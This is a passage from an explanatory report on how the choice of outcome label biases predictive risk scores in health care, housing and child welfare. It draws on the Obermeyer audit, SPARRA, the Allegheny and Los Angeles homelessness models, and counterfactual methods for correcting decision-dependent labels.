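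These results make the total-cost label hard to defend if the aim is to prevent crises. Compared with the patients flagged by the total-cost model, those flagged by the avoidable-cost model accounted for more of the spending on emergencies and hospital stays, more of the illness, and only 2.3 percentage points less of the total cost. The patients flagged by the chronic-conditions model accounted for almost as much of the avoidable cost as those flagged by the total-cost model. Avoidable cost looks like the best of the three labels for preventing crises, and chronic conditions looks like the best for finding the patients with the most illness to manage.

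Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions and could have compensated for the flawed label, but they did so only slightly. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection with the same enrolment rate at each score would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. This suggests that a hospital cannot rely on staff to correct a flawed label, although the comparison does not isolate doctors' judgement, because practical matters such as which clinic a patient attended also affected enrolment.

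The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer then repeated the work on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The two groups then kept the model's inputs and training method but replaced the cost label with an index combining health and cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

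This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the measured bias, because little else changed. It is weaker evidence that the new score was nearly fair. The researchers measured the improvement by counting chronic conditions, and the new label included predicted health, so some improvement was expected. Blood pressure and blood sugar readings would have been a more independent test. The 84% comes from an experiment, not a score in use. When the paper appeared, the researchers were still working unpaid with the manufacturer to improve the labels in a later version.

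### Illness that nobody has diagnosed

A count of chronic conditions is a better measure of illness than a bill, but it includes only the conditions that doctors have recorded. Suppose two people both have diabetes, high blood pressure and early kidney disease. One sees a doctor every three months and has regular blood tests, so the records show all three conditions. The other has seen a doctor once in two years, for a sprained wrist, and the records may show none. A model trained on these counts will learn to score people like the second patient as healthy.

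Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found this pattern in diabetes in their blood-test comparison. At the hospital in the Obermeyer audit, Black patients had fewer outpatient visits a year than White patients (4.31 compared with 4.94) even though they were sicker. The true gap in illness at equal scores may therefore have been larger than the recorded 4.8 conditions to 3.8. This is uncertain because Black patients also made more emergency visits, where hospital staff also record diagnoses.

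Test results are available only for patients whose doctors order the tests. The hospital's data also covered only insured primary care patients, so people without a doctor would have been missing whichever label was chosen.

Counting conditions also ignores their severity, so an underactive thyroid controlled by a daily tablet adds as much to the total as heart failure. In the audit, White patients more often had thyroid disease, while Black patients had more than twice the rate of kidney failure, so a count that gave more weight to severe illness might have shown an even wider gap. Payment rules can also distort the count, because an insurer that receives more money for sicker members has a reason to look for and record extra diagnoses.

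### What an emergency admission measures

Emergency hospital admissions seem to avoid much of this. Someone who has never been diagnosed can still arrive by ambulance, and the hospital will record the stay. Poor access to a doctor tends to lower spending on routine care, but it can raise emergency admissions by letting illnesses get worse. The Obermeyer data fit this pattern. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than White patients, but more emergency visits (0.35 a year compared with 0.19) and more hospital stays (0.13 compared with 0.09).

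Whether poor access to care causes an error in the label depends on what the programme is meant to do. If it is meant to prevent medical crises, a patient who can't get an appointment really is at higher risk and should score higher. If it is meant to find the people with the most underlying disease, that patient's hospital admission overstates how ill they are compared with someone who has a good doctor.

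Admission also depends on factors that have little to do with the patient's health. Living far from a hospital can make admission less likely or more likely. Someone who lives two hours away may put off going, but once they arrive, a doctor may be reluctant to send them home at night. When beds are short, doctors send home people they would otherwise have admitted. Even with the same number of beds, one doctor will admit a patient with chest pain for observation and another will arrange a clinic appointment for the next morning. Doctors may also admit a frail person who lives alone and discharge another with the same symptoms who has family at home.

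Suppose 1,000 frail patients live in each of two towns, and 100 in each town become seriously ill during the year. Town A has a nearby hospital with spare beds, which admits 90 of the seriously ill and another 45 people for observation. Town B's hospital is distant and full, and it admits 70 of the seriously ill and 9 others. The admission rate, which serves as the label, is 13.5% in Town A and 7.9% in Town B, although the risk of serious illness is 10% in both. A model that knows where patients live, or how often a hospital has admitted them before, will rank Town A's patients higher.

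### Which admissions are avoidable

A health system that wants to prevent admissions needs to predict the preventable ones. Researchers usually identify these by diagnosis, using a list of "ambulatory care sensitive conditions", such as asthma, diabetes and heart failure, for which good primary care should often keep people out of hospital. An admission counts as avoidable if its main diagnosis is on the list. This method costs little because hospitals already record diagnoses, and it applies the same rule to every hospital.

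The main dispute is whether a diagnosis can show that a particular admission was avoidable. A patient with severe heart failure may take every tablet, see a nurse each week and still need a hospital bed. An older person's hip fracture is usually not on the list of avoidable admissions, even if a change of medication would have prevented the fall that caused it. Such lists are more useful for comparing areas than for judging individual cases, but a risk score has to be trained on individual cases. Even between areas, a high admission rate may mean that more people have the disease rather than that their doctors are worse.

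Lists of avoidable admissions also include different conditions, and whether an admission is avoidable depends partly on who is expected to prevent it. A family doctor can adjust an inhaler but can't repair a damp flat, so a city may be able to prevent an asthma admission that a clinic can't. Coding adds more uncertainty, because a breathless patient with both heart and lung disease may leave hospital with either of these, or pneumonia, recorded as the main diagnosis. Doctors could review the notes of each admission instead, but this takes a lot of time, and they will sometimes disagree.

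The "avoidable cost" that Obermeyer and colleagues used is much broader than these lists, since it covers emergency visits and hospital stays in general. It includes events that no care programme could have prevented. A narrower definition excludes many of these events, but it gives a model fewer cases to learn from and depends more on coding. Developers should probably train on the broad outcome and then check whether the score also predicts the narrower one, as the Allegheny developers did when they compared their placement score with hospital injuries.

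### Scotland's SPARRA score

Public Health Scotland produces a score called SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission). It estimates a person's probability of an emergency inpatient admission in the next year, on a scale from 1 to 99, according to *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics* (2024). The agency calculates scores every month for about 80% of Scottish residents, according to the Vallejos research group's page *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*.

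Emergency admission is common enough to train a model on. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (2024) reports that about 395,000 residents, or 1 in 14, had at least one between April 2021 and March 2022. Together they had around 600,000, nearly 54% of all hospital admissions. The average stay was 6.8 days, compared with 3.6 for planned admissions. SPARRA's label records only whether a person had an emergency admission, so it does not distinguish one night under observation from a month in intensive care, or one admission from five.

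The model's inputs come largely from the same services as its label. *Using machine learning to identify frequent attendance at accident and emergency services* (2025) lists earlier inpatient and psychiatric admissions, emergency and outpatient attendances, prescriptions and demographic details, which a logistic regression combines into a probability. These are sensible predictors, since someone who has been in hospital three times this year may well go back. But a person with an untreated illness and no prescriptions will look much like a healthy person in these records. The score is therefore likely to find patients whose known illnesses are getting worse more reliably than it finds patients the health service has missed.

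SPARRA has two main uses, and its label suits the first better. Health boards can add up the scores to estimate future demand for hospital care, and emergency admissions are what they want to predict, whatever combination of illness, distance and medical habit produces them. Family doctors can look up individual scores and offer closer follow-up to patients at high risk. For this second use, the label is a proxy outcome for a deterioration that the doctor could prevent, and the research on SPARRA's behaviour across demographic groups says only that "some of these events can be averted".

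A doctor also cannot tell from a high score alone what to do. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) points out that emergency admissions have many causes and that the right response varies greatly between patients. The paper contrasts SPARRA with a score that hospitals use to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor who sees a high sepsis score knows which condition to look for, but with a high SPARRA score the doctor has to work out whether the danger comes from heart disease, a risk of falling or something else. Trials such as PRISMATIC, which tested a similar score in Wales, are needed to find out whether such scores reduce admissions.

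Researchers have since developed a fourth version that uses more flexible machine-learning methods. The University of Edinburgh's *AI tool predicts risk of emergency hospital visits* (2024) reports that this version identifies more of the people who go on to have emergency admissions and estimates individual risks more accurately, and that Public Health Scotland would begin promoting it. Better prediction of admissions clearly helps planning. For prevention, it is more informative to know how well the score performs for different reasons for admission, which *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool* analyses. A score that predicts heart failure admissions well and injury admissions poorly is more useful to a family doctor than one would expect from its overall accuracy.

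### US rules on patient care decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule applying this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools", which include any tool that a hospital, doctor or insurer uses to support clinical decisions. The department's explanation in the Federal Register (2024) cites the Obermeyer audit. The rule does not cover billing or scheduling software unless it affects clinical decisions.

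AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* reproduces the rule, which has three parts. Organisations must not discriminate through such tools. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that "measure race, color, national origin, sex, age, or disability", and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify. The general ban took effect in July 2024 and the other two duties in May 2025, according to the HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025).

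The duty to look for risky tools depends on a tool's inputs, but the fault in the Obermeyer case was in the label. The cost score did not use race, so a hospital that searched for tools with a race input would have missed it. The score did use age and sex, which should have brought it within the duty, but the office advises that age often has a legitimate clinical purpose and may need little mitigation. The office also suggests checking whether a tool's output changes with the patient's recorded race, a check the cost score would have passed because race was not an input.

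Other parts of the guidance are more useful against a bad label. The office recommends auditing tools under real conditions and reading published research on them. If an organisation knows, or should know, that a tool could discriminate, HHS also expects it to consult public sources or ask the developer for information. But the rule does not require hospitals to obtain the training data or ask what outcome the model predicts. Adding that question would take little effort, since a vendor can answer it in a sentence.

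In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. It left the section on decision tools in place, and a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed that the provisions not struck down remain in force.

In July 2026, HHS made a separate change that matters more for label bias. It ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. A practice has a disparate impact when it harms one group more than another, even if no one intended it. HHS argued that its old rules went beyond the law and encouraged organisations to make decisions by race to avoid liability. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) explains that one of the removed provisions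 had prohibited ways of running a programme that have a discriminatory effect.

The cost score is almost a textbook case of disparate impact, because its developers left out race, chose a label that the whole industry used and produced the disparity unintentionally. LeadingAge, an association of providers of services for older people, notes that the July change applies only to Title VI, so the wording of the Section 1557 rule on decision tools stands. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, and it is unclear whether HHS would now treat an unintended racial gap as a violation. HHS still accepts statistical disparities, alongside other evidence, as a sign of intentional discrimination. A hospital that keeps using a score after an audit has shown such a gap may therefore be in a weaker legal position than one that never checked, which gives hospitals a reason not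 to audit their scores.

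## Housing scores trained on eviction filings and shelter records

No US agency keeps a complete record of who has lost a home. In most counties, the closest substitute is the court's file of eviction cases, but "eviction" can refer to several different events.

Suppose a tenant falls two months behind on rent. The landlord sends a notice to pay or leave, then files a case in court. If the court issues a judgment for the landlord and the tenant still doesn't leave, an officer carries out a lockout. The tenant might then rent another flat, sleep on a cousin's sofa or enter a shelter. A landlord can also avoid the court by threatening the tenant, paying them to leave, changing the locks or shutting off the water. HUD, the US housing department, points out that these informal evictions leave no official record.

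A developer could use any of these events as the label for a preventive risk score, but each is recorded for a different set of households.

### From a notice to a lockout

Most landlords send eviction notices without telling any public body, so there is no reliable national figure for how many notices lead to a court case. A tenant who moves out when the notice arrives never appears in the court's records.

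Even eviction filings are hard to count. Gromis, Fellows and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating eviction prevalence across the United States*, found that court data alone miss about a million filings a year because they leave out some counties.

Roughly half of renters who face an eviction filing lose the case. According to the Eviction Lab (2023), a research group at Princeton University, about one in five Black adult renters lived in a household that faced a filing each year between 2007 and 2016, and about one in ten were evicted. For white renters, the figures were one in 24 and one in 40. By these rounded numbers, a filing led to eviction for 50% of Black renters and 60% of white renters, so a score trained on filings would exaggerate the already large racial gap in evictions.

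Some tenants keep their homes after an eviction judgment because the landlord agrees to let them stay. Lockouts are much rarer than filings. The Network for Public Health Law's *Deterring Serial Eviction Filing* (2025) reports that Baltimore landlords file about 140,000 cases a year for 125,000 rental homes, and that 6,500 of those cases, or 4.6%, end in removal. Many of the other tenants pay what they owe, win in court or reach an agreement.

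Lockout records still undercount tenants who lose their homes, because many leave before an officer arrives. The Los Angeles Times' *Can L.A. stop homelessness before it starts?* (2025) describes a 26-year-old whose case manager thought she should move out during an eviction case to keep an eviction off her record. A model trained on judgments or lockouts would count a tenant who does this in time as safe, even though she lost her home.

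### Filing as a way to collect rent

Few filings end in removal, partly because many landlords don't want the flat back. *Serial Eviction Filings* (Leung, Hepburn and Desmond, 2020) found that some landlords file to remove a tenant, while others file repeatedly against the same tenant to collect rent and fees. Their journal article, *Serial Eviction Filing*, estimates that each filing costs a typical renter household about $180 in fines and fees, raising its monthly housing cost by 20%.

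How often tenants face repeat eviction filings depends heavily on the landlord. In Washington, D.C., landlords with more properties were more likely to file repeatedly, and their repeat filings were less likely to end in removal, according to *Large Landlords More Likely to Engage in Serial Eviction Filing*, a summary of 2014 to 2019 court data by the housing coalition NLIHC. Public housing agencies also file repeatedly. *No Safe Harbor* (2023) reports that among tenants who faced a filing, 46.8% of those in public housing faced more than one at the same address, compared with 28.4% of other tenants.

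Filing is also cheap, at $139 in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, according to Texas Housers' *When eviction becomes business as usual* (2026). Repeat filing is most common where rents are in the middle of the market and less common where they are lowest, perhaps because landlords there cannot count on collecting the fees. Two tenants who are equally late with the rent can therefore have very different chances of a filing, and the poorer tenant may be less likely to face one.

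Eviction filings are a reasonable label for some purposes. Even a dismissed case stays on a tenant's record, where tenant-screening companies can find it, and it can make the next flat much harder to get. If a programme aims to spare tenants court fees and a damaging record, a filing is very close to the harm the programme is meant to prevent. Filings are a much worse label for a programme that aims to keep people housed.

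### Evictions that never reach a court

In 2017, the American Housing Survey began asking renters about informal as well as formal evictions. In *Estimating the Prevalence of Eviction in the United States*, Gromis and Desmond (2021) analysed the answers of households that had moved out of a rented home in the previous two years. Of these, 6.2% said they had no choice about moving. Informal evictions made up 72.3% of the forced moves and formal evictions 13.1%, or 5.5 informal evictions for every formal one. In another 6.4%, tenants had missed a rent payment and left because they feared eviction.

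The true ratio of informal to formal evictions is probably lower. The survey's formal eviction rate, 0.8%, was 65% below the 2.3% the Eviction Lab found in court records. Some of the gap is expected, because the survey counts displaced households among recent movers, whereas the court data count judgments among all renters. But the survey also samples only homes, so it misses families in shelters, and it covers only each household's latest move. If undercounting explained the whole gap, and the survey had caught every informal eviction, the ratio would fall to about 1.9 to 1. An earlier survey in Milwaukee found a ratio of 2 to 1.

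In New York City, by contrast, a separate survey found that formal evictions were almost twice as common as informal ones. Gromis and Desmond suggest that the city's strong tenant protections give people a reason to defend themselves in court. At that ratio, court records would still miss about a third of evictions.

The households missing from the records also differ from those in them. The Eviction Lab warns that foreign-born renters without legal documents may be especially likely to face informal or illegal evictions. But Gromis and Desmond note that some informally evicted tenants may have more money than those who end up in court, and that they don't have an eviction record when they look for a new home. An informal eviction may therefore be less likely to lead to homelessness, though there are no good data on this.

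Many people who become homeless had no lease to lose. Kushel, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a New Understanding*, surveyed people experiencing homelessness across California. Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting and Preventing Homelessness in Los Angeles*, report from that survey that only 32% had previously been leaseholders, while 49% had lived somewhere without a formal lease or mortgage. Many people in that position are doubled up, meaning they live in someone else's home, and no one files an eviction case if their host asks them to leave.

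### Rent aid that follows the filings

Suppose a city can give rent aid to 1,000 households and chooses those with the highest predicted risk of an eviction filing. Some candidates live in large blocks where the landlord files whenever rent is late. Others rent from small landlords, some of whom avoid court and simply tell tenants to leave. The rest are doubled up with relatives.

| | Large blocks | Small landlords | Doubled up |
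|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Face a filing within a year | 400 | 50 | 0 |
| Lose their home within a year | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Lose their home after a filing | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The score correctly ranks the large blocks highest, so all the aid goes there. The aid helps 1,000 households, including 20 of the 240 that would otherwise lose their homes. Choosing 1,000 households at random would reach about 80 of the 240.

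The numbers are invented, but two of the ratios are realistic. In the large blocks, 5% of filings end with the tenant losing the home, about the same as Baltimore's removal rate. The small landlords' tenants face four informal evictions for each formal one, which is between the Milwaukee and national estimates. The figure for doubled-up households is a guess.

The false-recording rate in the label formula accounts for much of the error here, because 380 of the 400 filings in the large blocks are against tenants who keep their homes. Predicting filings more accurately would not reduce this error.

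The aid to the large blocks does some good, because it spares some tenants fees and a court record. To help the doubled-up households, the city would need a different kind of assistance, such as flexible cash, as well as a different label, because rent aid is hard to give to someone who pays no rent to a landlord.

### Ranking tenants in court by their risk of homelessness

In *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*, Vajiac, Frey and colleagues (2024) used eviction filings to decide which tenants to consider, but not as the label. They worked with Allegheny County, which gives rent aid to tenants who apply, on a first-come, first-served basis. Many applicants have already lost their homes by the time they reach the front of the queue.

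The model covers tenants who are not already homeless and who have had an open eviction case or lost one in the past four months. It predicts whether each will use homelessness services, such as a shelter, in the next 12 months. The researchers built about 7,000 variables from court, benefits, health and child welfare records covering 2012 to 2023. Each month, the model picks the 100 tenants at highest risk, the number the county can help.

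About 2% of tenants facing eviction use homelessness services within a year. Among the 100 tenants selected by the model, the average is 20%, compared with 3% for an approximation of the county's queue. Ranking tenants by how recently they used homelessness services achieves 15%, so most of the improvement over the queue does not require a model.

The researchers also ran the model on live data without acting on its results. Of the 100 tenants it picked in September 2022, 22 used homelessness services within a year, and 17 of those had neither asked for rent aid nor received it. This is good evidence that the model finds people the queue misses.

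Vajiac and colleagues acknowledge that their label misses people who sleep on sofas, in cars or on the street without using services. They argue that this matters less in Allegheny County, where most homeless people use a shelter at some point, especially in winter, and a 12-month window always includes a winter. On the night of a recent county count, 83% of homeless people were in shelters. This is a fair defence for rough sleepers, but a count of shelters and streets does not cover people on sofas. The model also excludes tenants whose landlords evict them informally, because they have no eviction filing.

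The model's most serious weakness is that it misses nearly all the people who become homeless for the first time, who make up about half of those who become homeless. It found only 4% of them, compared with 55% of those who had been homeless before. Part of the gap may be due to who appears in shelter records, since people who already know the shelter system may turn to it sooner than people who still have friends to stay with. In one cohort, over 80% of the tenants who received rent aid under the existing system had never been homeless, so switching to the model would move money from people at risk of a first spell of homelessness to people at risk of another. The county should be aware of this shift when it decides whether to switch, though it may well be the right choice because the second group's recorded risk is much higher.

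### The Allegheny Housing Assessment

Allegheny County also scores people who are already homeless. The Allegheny Housing Assessment ranks them from 1 to 10 for a limited supply of supported and subsidised housing. It replaced the VI-SPDAT questionnaire in August 2020, after research had found racial bias in the questionnaire. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) describes the VI-SPDAT as the most common tool of its kind in the United States.

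The score is meant to predict the harm people suffer because they stay unhoused, such as assault, untreated illness or death. No single record covers all these harms, so the developers chose three events in the following year as proxies: a psychiatric hospital stay, four or more emergency room visits, and a booking into the county jail. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2026) calls such events "indicators of harm" that it wants to prevent.

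Jail bookings and emergency visits are serious events, and the county can count them without asking people in crisis to describe their problems. But the counts also depend on policing, the availability of hospital beds and people's willingness to seek care. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2020) noted that bookings and visits had both fallen during the pandemic, though it seems unlikely that living without a home had become safer.

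The county then found that the score was hardly better than guessing at predicting who would still be homeless, or homeless again, in the following year. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) describes an update that added a fourth label, any shelter stay or contact with street outreach workers. The new label has half the weight, and the other three have a sixth each.

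| Outcome within a year | Share of people with it | AUC of old score | AUC of updated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric hospital stay | 12.1% | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Four or more emergency visits | 23.9% | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Jail booking | 15.6% | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Shelter stay or outreach contact | 31.6% | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The county justified the change by arguing that housing almost eliminates the risk of future homelessness, so people at high risk have the most to gain. The change barely reduced accuracy in predicting the other outcomes, which makes it easy to defend.

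A model trained only on homelessness had an AUC of 0.71 for homelessness but 0.55 for both psychiatric stays and emergency visits, which shows how little the labels have in common. The weights on the labels therefore matter a great deal. More data cannot determine them, because they reflect how bad the county thinks another spell of homelessness is compared with a night in jail or a psychiatric stay.

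The county also checked the score against deaths, which depend less on what any agency does. Among people who scored 8 or more, the death rate was 4.4% with the updated score and 4.5% with the old one, and the figures for fatal overdoses were also nearly identical. The new label changed who gets priority for housing but barely changed how well the score identifies the people most likely to die.

The change favours men, because 38% of them had a recorded spell of homelessness within a year, compared with 26% of women. Among single people with the top score, the share of women fell from 30% to 23%. Among families with scores high enough to make housing likely, the share headed by men rose from 17% to 29%. The county concludes that the update "does not substantially shift the allocation of resources", which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The shift may be justified if men are actually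 at higher risk. But if women more often move in with someone unsafe instead of entering a shelter, they would be counted as housed.

The county trained the updated score on 18,008 assessments, from 2016 to mid-2024, of people who did not receive this housing. About a quarter were of people not enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The county left these assessments out when training the two hospital models because it could not observe those people's hospital visits. Someone who sleeps rough and avoids hospitals, outreach workers and the police would have none of the four labels, however much danger they were in.

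### Los Angeles County's prevention programme

Los Angeles County's Homelessness Prevention Unit calls people who have not asked for help and offers them a case manager and financial assistance averaging $6,469. Los Angeles County (2025) says it does this because those at highest risk often have no connection to existing services. Clients do not need a lease or an eviction notice, so the programme can help people who are doubled up.

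The California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California, built the model that picks them. The label is any sign of homelessness in benefits, health or homeless services records over the next 18 months. The model uses 580 variables from the county's health, benefits, sheriff, probation and homeless services records. It covers about 100,000 housed people who have recently used county services, and 7% of them later receive the label. Among the roughly 10,000 people on the high-risk list, 24% do.

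This label is much broader than shelter use. *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit* (Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,620 people whom the programme tried to contact in 2022 and early 2023. About 73% of them had a homelessness flag from the benefits office in the previous five years, but only about 6% had used temporary housing or street outreach. A model trained on shelter records alone would have missed most of that history. By this measure, most of the people the programme tried to reach had been homeless before, as in Allegheny County.

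Even among people the model covers, the list misses most of those who become homeless. The California Policy Lab's *The Homelessness Prevention Unit* reports that, among people who became homeless, the list missed 56% of Black people, 63% of white people and 65% of Hispanic people. The lab accepted the lower error rate for Black residents because discrimination has put them at greater risk. But comparing these rates cannot show whether homelessness is less likely to be recorded for some groups.

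The model leaves out anyone who has not recently used county services, such as a worker who loses a job and moves into a car without claiming benefits. Vajiac and colleagues think label bias is likely in the Los Angeles model, because many homeless people in warm places never use homelessness services. The model's use of benefits and health records weakens that criticism, but it still cannot count rough sleepers who avoid both benefits offices and clinics.

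Only 42 people on the 2019 high-risk list were among the 2,522 enrolled in other prevention programmes. The lab presents this as evidence that the model finds a different population. It does, but the lab acknowledges that this is partly because of the eligibility rules, which require recent use of county services and exclude people who recently enrolled in homelessness services.

The first results, published in July 2025, show how much a programme's apparent success can depend on the choice of label. Blackwell and colleagues compared the 335 people who enrolled with the 1,285 who did not, adjusting for differences in their records.

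| Outcome within 18 months | Enrolled | Not enrolled (adjusted) | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary housing or street outreach | 1.8% | 6.2% | 71% lower |
| Any recorded homelessness | 26.6% | 30.9% | 14% lower |

The report's headline figure is the 71%. The 14% is for the outcome the model predicts, and it was not statistically significant. The two differences are almost the same in absolute terms, at 4.4 and 4.3 percentage points. If the programme caused them, it kept about four people in every hundred out of recorded homelessness, which would be worthwhile but far less than "71%" suggests.

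The programme may not have caused the better outcomes among people who enrolled, because people who answer a stranger's call and accept help probably differ from those who don't. For example, someone in the middle of an eviction case may be harder to reach, and the county's data do not include eviction cases. Blackwell and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They also found that people did better when the programme had assigned them to case managers who enrolled more of their contacts. Those assignments were largely random, so this is stronger evidence that the programme helps, though the result could reflect better case managers as well as higher enrolment.

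The lab's director told LAist, a local news site, that 90% of participants complete the programme and are still housed. That figure is weak evidence on its own that the programme works, because about three quarters of the people on the high-risk list have no recorded homelessness over a much longer period, with or without help.

A randomised trial began in February 2023, and the lab expects results in 2027. The county offers help to one randomly chosen group from the high-risk list and never contacts the other. The trial needs about 1,000 enrolled participants because roughly 65% of the people chosen for help do not enrol, which dilutes any effect.

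Random selection will account for differences between people who answer the phone and people who don't, but the trial's main outcome is still any recorded homelessness. Case managers help clients get benefits and medical care, which brings them into contact with more officials who could record them as homeless. The trial could therefore understate how much the programme helps. A survey asking both groups where they had been sleeping would show whether this happened.

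## Outcomes shaped by the decisions already taken

Hotline workers and doctors, like Los Angeles County's case managers, influence the records that later serve as labels. Their decisions can determine whether a label exists, and their help can reduce the harm it records.

### Labels that exist only after a decision

A court rarely removes a child from home unless someone has investigated the family. When staff screen out a call, the county therefore does not learn whether an investigation would have led to a removal. For version 2 of the Allegheny tool, Vaithianathan and colleagues extracted 82,211 records from calls between April 2010 and July 2014. They kept the 45,801 in which staff had screened the child in and excluded the other 44%. The model's reported AUC comes from a test on 13,577 of the records they kept, so it measures performance only on calls that staff had already judged worth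 investigating. In daily use, the tool also scores the kinds of call that staff used to screen out.

Researchers call it the selective labels problem when a decision determines whether an outcome can be observed. *The Selective Labels Problem* illustrates it with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases that person. Similarly, banks don't learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid their loans. According to Liu and colleagues, researchers found that testing credit models only on approved applicants misrepresented how accurate and fair the models were for all applicants.

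Excluding the screened-out children was still better than counting them as safe. Courts removed a few of them, usually after a later call, but for the rest "no removal" may only mean that nobody investigated. A model trained on all 82,211 records would partly have learned which families staff tend not to investigate.

In intensive care, a decision can produce the outcome that doctors predicted. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient they expect never to recover. The patient dies, and nobody learns whether the doctors were right. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) points out that the label depends on the same judgement the model is meant to support. A model trained on these deaths would tend to confirm the doctors' pessimistic predictions.

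### When help works, the people helped look safe

Decision dependence, in which past help changes the recorded outcome, can distort labels even when no one's label is missing. Let T be 1 if the agency intervened and 0 if it did not, and let Y be 1 if the outcome then occurred and 0 if it did not. Each person experiences either Y(0), the outcome without intervention, or Y(1), the outcome with it, but never both.

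An agency that wants to help the people in most danger needs E[Y(0) | X], the probability of harm without intervention for people with recorded facts X. A model trained on all past cases estimates E[Y | X] instead, which mixes the outcomes of people the agency helped with those of people it did not:

E[Y | X] = P(T = 1 | X) · E[Y(1) | X, T = 1] + P(T = 0 | X) · E[Y(0) | X, T = 0]

Suppose an agency serves two districts of 1,000 families each and records all harm perfectly.

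| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate without help | 30% | 20% |
| Harm rate with help | 10% | not applicable |
| Share of families helped | 80% | 0% |
| Harmed families who had help | 80 | 0 |
| Harmed families who had no help | 60 | 200 |
| Recorded harm rate | 14% | 20% |

A model trained on these records ranks Southside higher, although Northside families are in more danger without help. If the agency therefore moved all 800 places to Southside, and help cut harm by two thirds there too, the number of harmed families would rise from 340 to about 393.

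The error equals the share of families helped multiplied by the reduction in harm. In this example, the ranking reverses once more than half of Northside has received help. If an agency has helped few people, or its help reduces harm only slightly, the error is small.

Zhang and Coston estimate that, for real calls in Allegheny County, about 30% of children would be reported again within six months if staff screened out every call, compared with 20% if they screened in every call. The recorded rate was 25%. An average effect of ten percentage points could reverse the order of groups with similar risks, but probably not of groups whose risks are far apart.

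E[Y | X] is the right quantity for some purposes, such as forecasting a health board's demand for beds, because future patients will also get care. But such a forecast holds only while the agency keeps helping the same kinds of people in the same way. Liu and colleagues warn that it can fail when a pilot programme ends or expands, or when another county adopts the model. They cite research on "zombie predictions", which overestimate defendants' risk because they do not account for recent bail reforms.

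Past help can also make a fair score look unfair. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical school where everyone who gets tutoring passes an exam, but only boys can attend the tutoring because it clashes with girls' sports practice. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without tutoring will seem to raise more false alarms about boys than about girls, because some of the boys it flags got tutoring and passed.

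Correcting this apparent unfairness can do harm. Using simulated data, Coston and colleagues took a score that was equally accurate for two groups when judged by outcomes without intervention, then applied a standard method that equalises error rates against recorded outcomes. Among people who would have had the bad outcome without help, the score had fallen short of 1 by an average of 0.50 in both groups. After the adjustment, the average shortfall was 0.58 in the group that had received more help and 0.64 in the group that had received less, so the adjustment did more harm to the group that was already underserved.

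### Training on the cases nobody helped

Coston and colleagues propose a remedy that is simple to carry out. The developer trains the model only on people who did not get the intervention, then uses it to score everyone. In the example, 60 of the 200 Northside families who got no help suffered harm, which gives the correct risk of 30%.

This works under three assumptions:

- Consistency: the recorded outcome of someone without the intervention is Y(0), and helping one family does not change another's outcome.
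- Ignorability: among people with the same X, the decision to help was unrelated to what would have happened without help.
- Overlap: people with every combination of facts X had some chance of going without help.

The derivation takes one line:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The first equality follows from ignorability and the second from consistency. Overlap ensures that there are cases from which to estimate the last term.

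A developer can also weight each untreated case by 1 / P(T = 0 | X). Each Northside family without help then counts five times, because only one in five went without, and the 60 harmed families count as 300 in 1,000. Weighting is useful when data are scarce or the model is too simple to fit every group well. It did not improve Coston and colleagues' results on their large Allegheny data set.

The test of the model needs the same correction. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that the data available for evaluation come from the decision system that people want to improve. Coston and colleagues therefore estimate each person's outcome without intervention as

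s₀(X) + (1 − T) / (1 − π(X)) · (Y − s₀(X))

where s₀(X) is the predicted probability of harm without help and π(X) is the estimated probability of getting help. For people who had help, only the prediction counts. For people who had none, the formula adds the prediction's error, with more weight where going without help was rare. Statisticians call this method doubly robust because the average comes out right in large samples if either s₀ or π is correct, even if the other is wrong.

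Coston and colleagues compared two models on more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny County's hotline, using re-referral within six months as the label. They trained an ordinary model on all the calls and a corrected model on only the screened-out calls. The ordinary model looked better when judged by recorded outcomes, and the two looked about equal on screened-out calls alone. The corrected model did better on the doubly robust test, which also showed that the ordinary model underestimated the risk of screening out a call.

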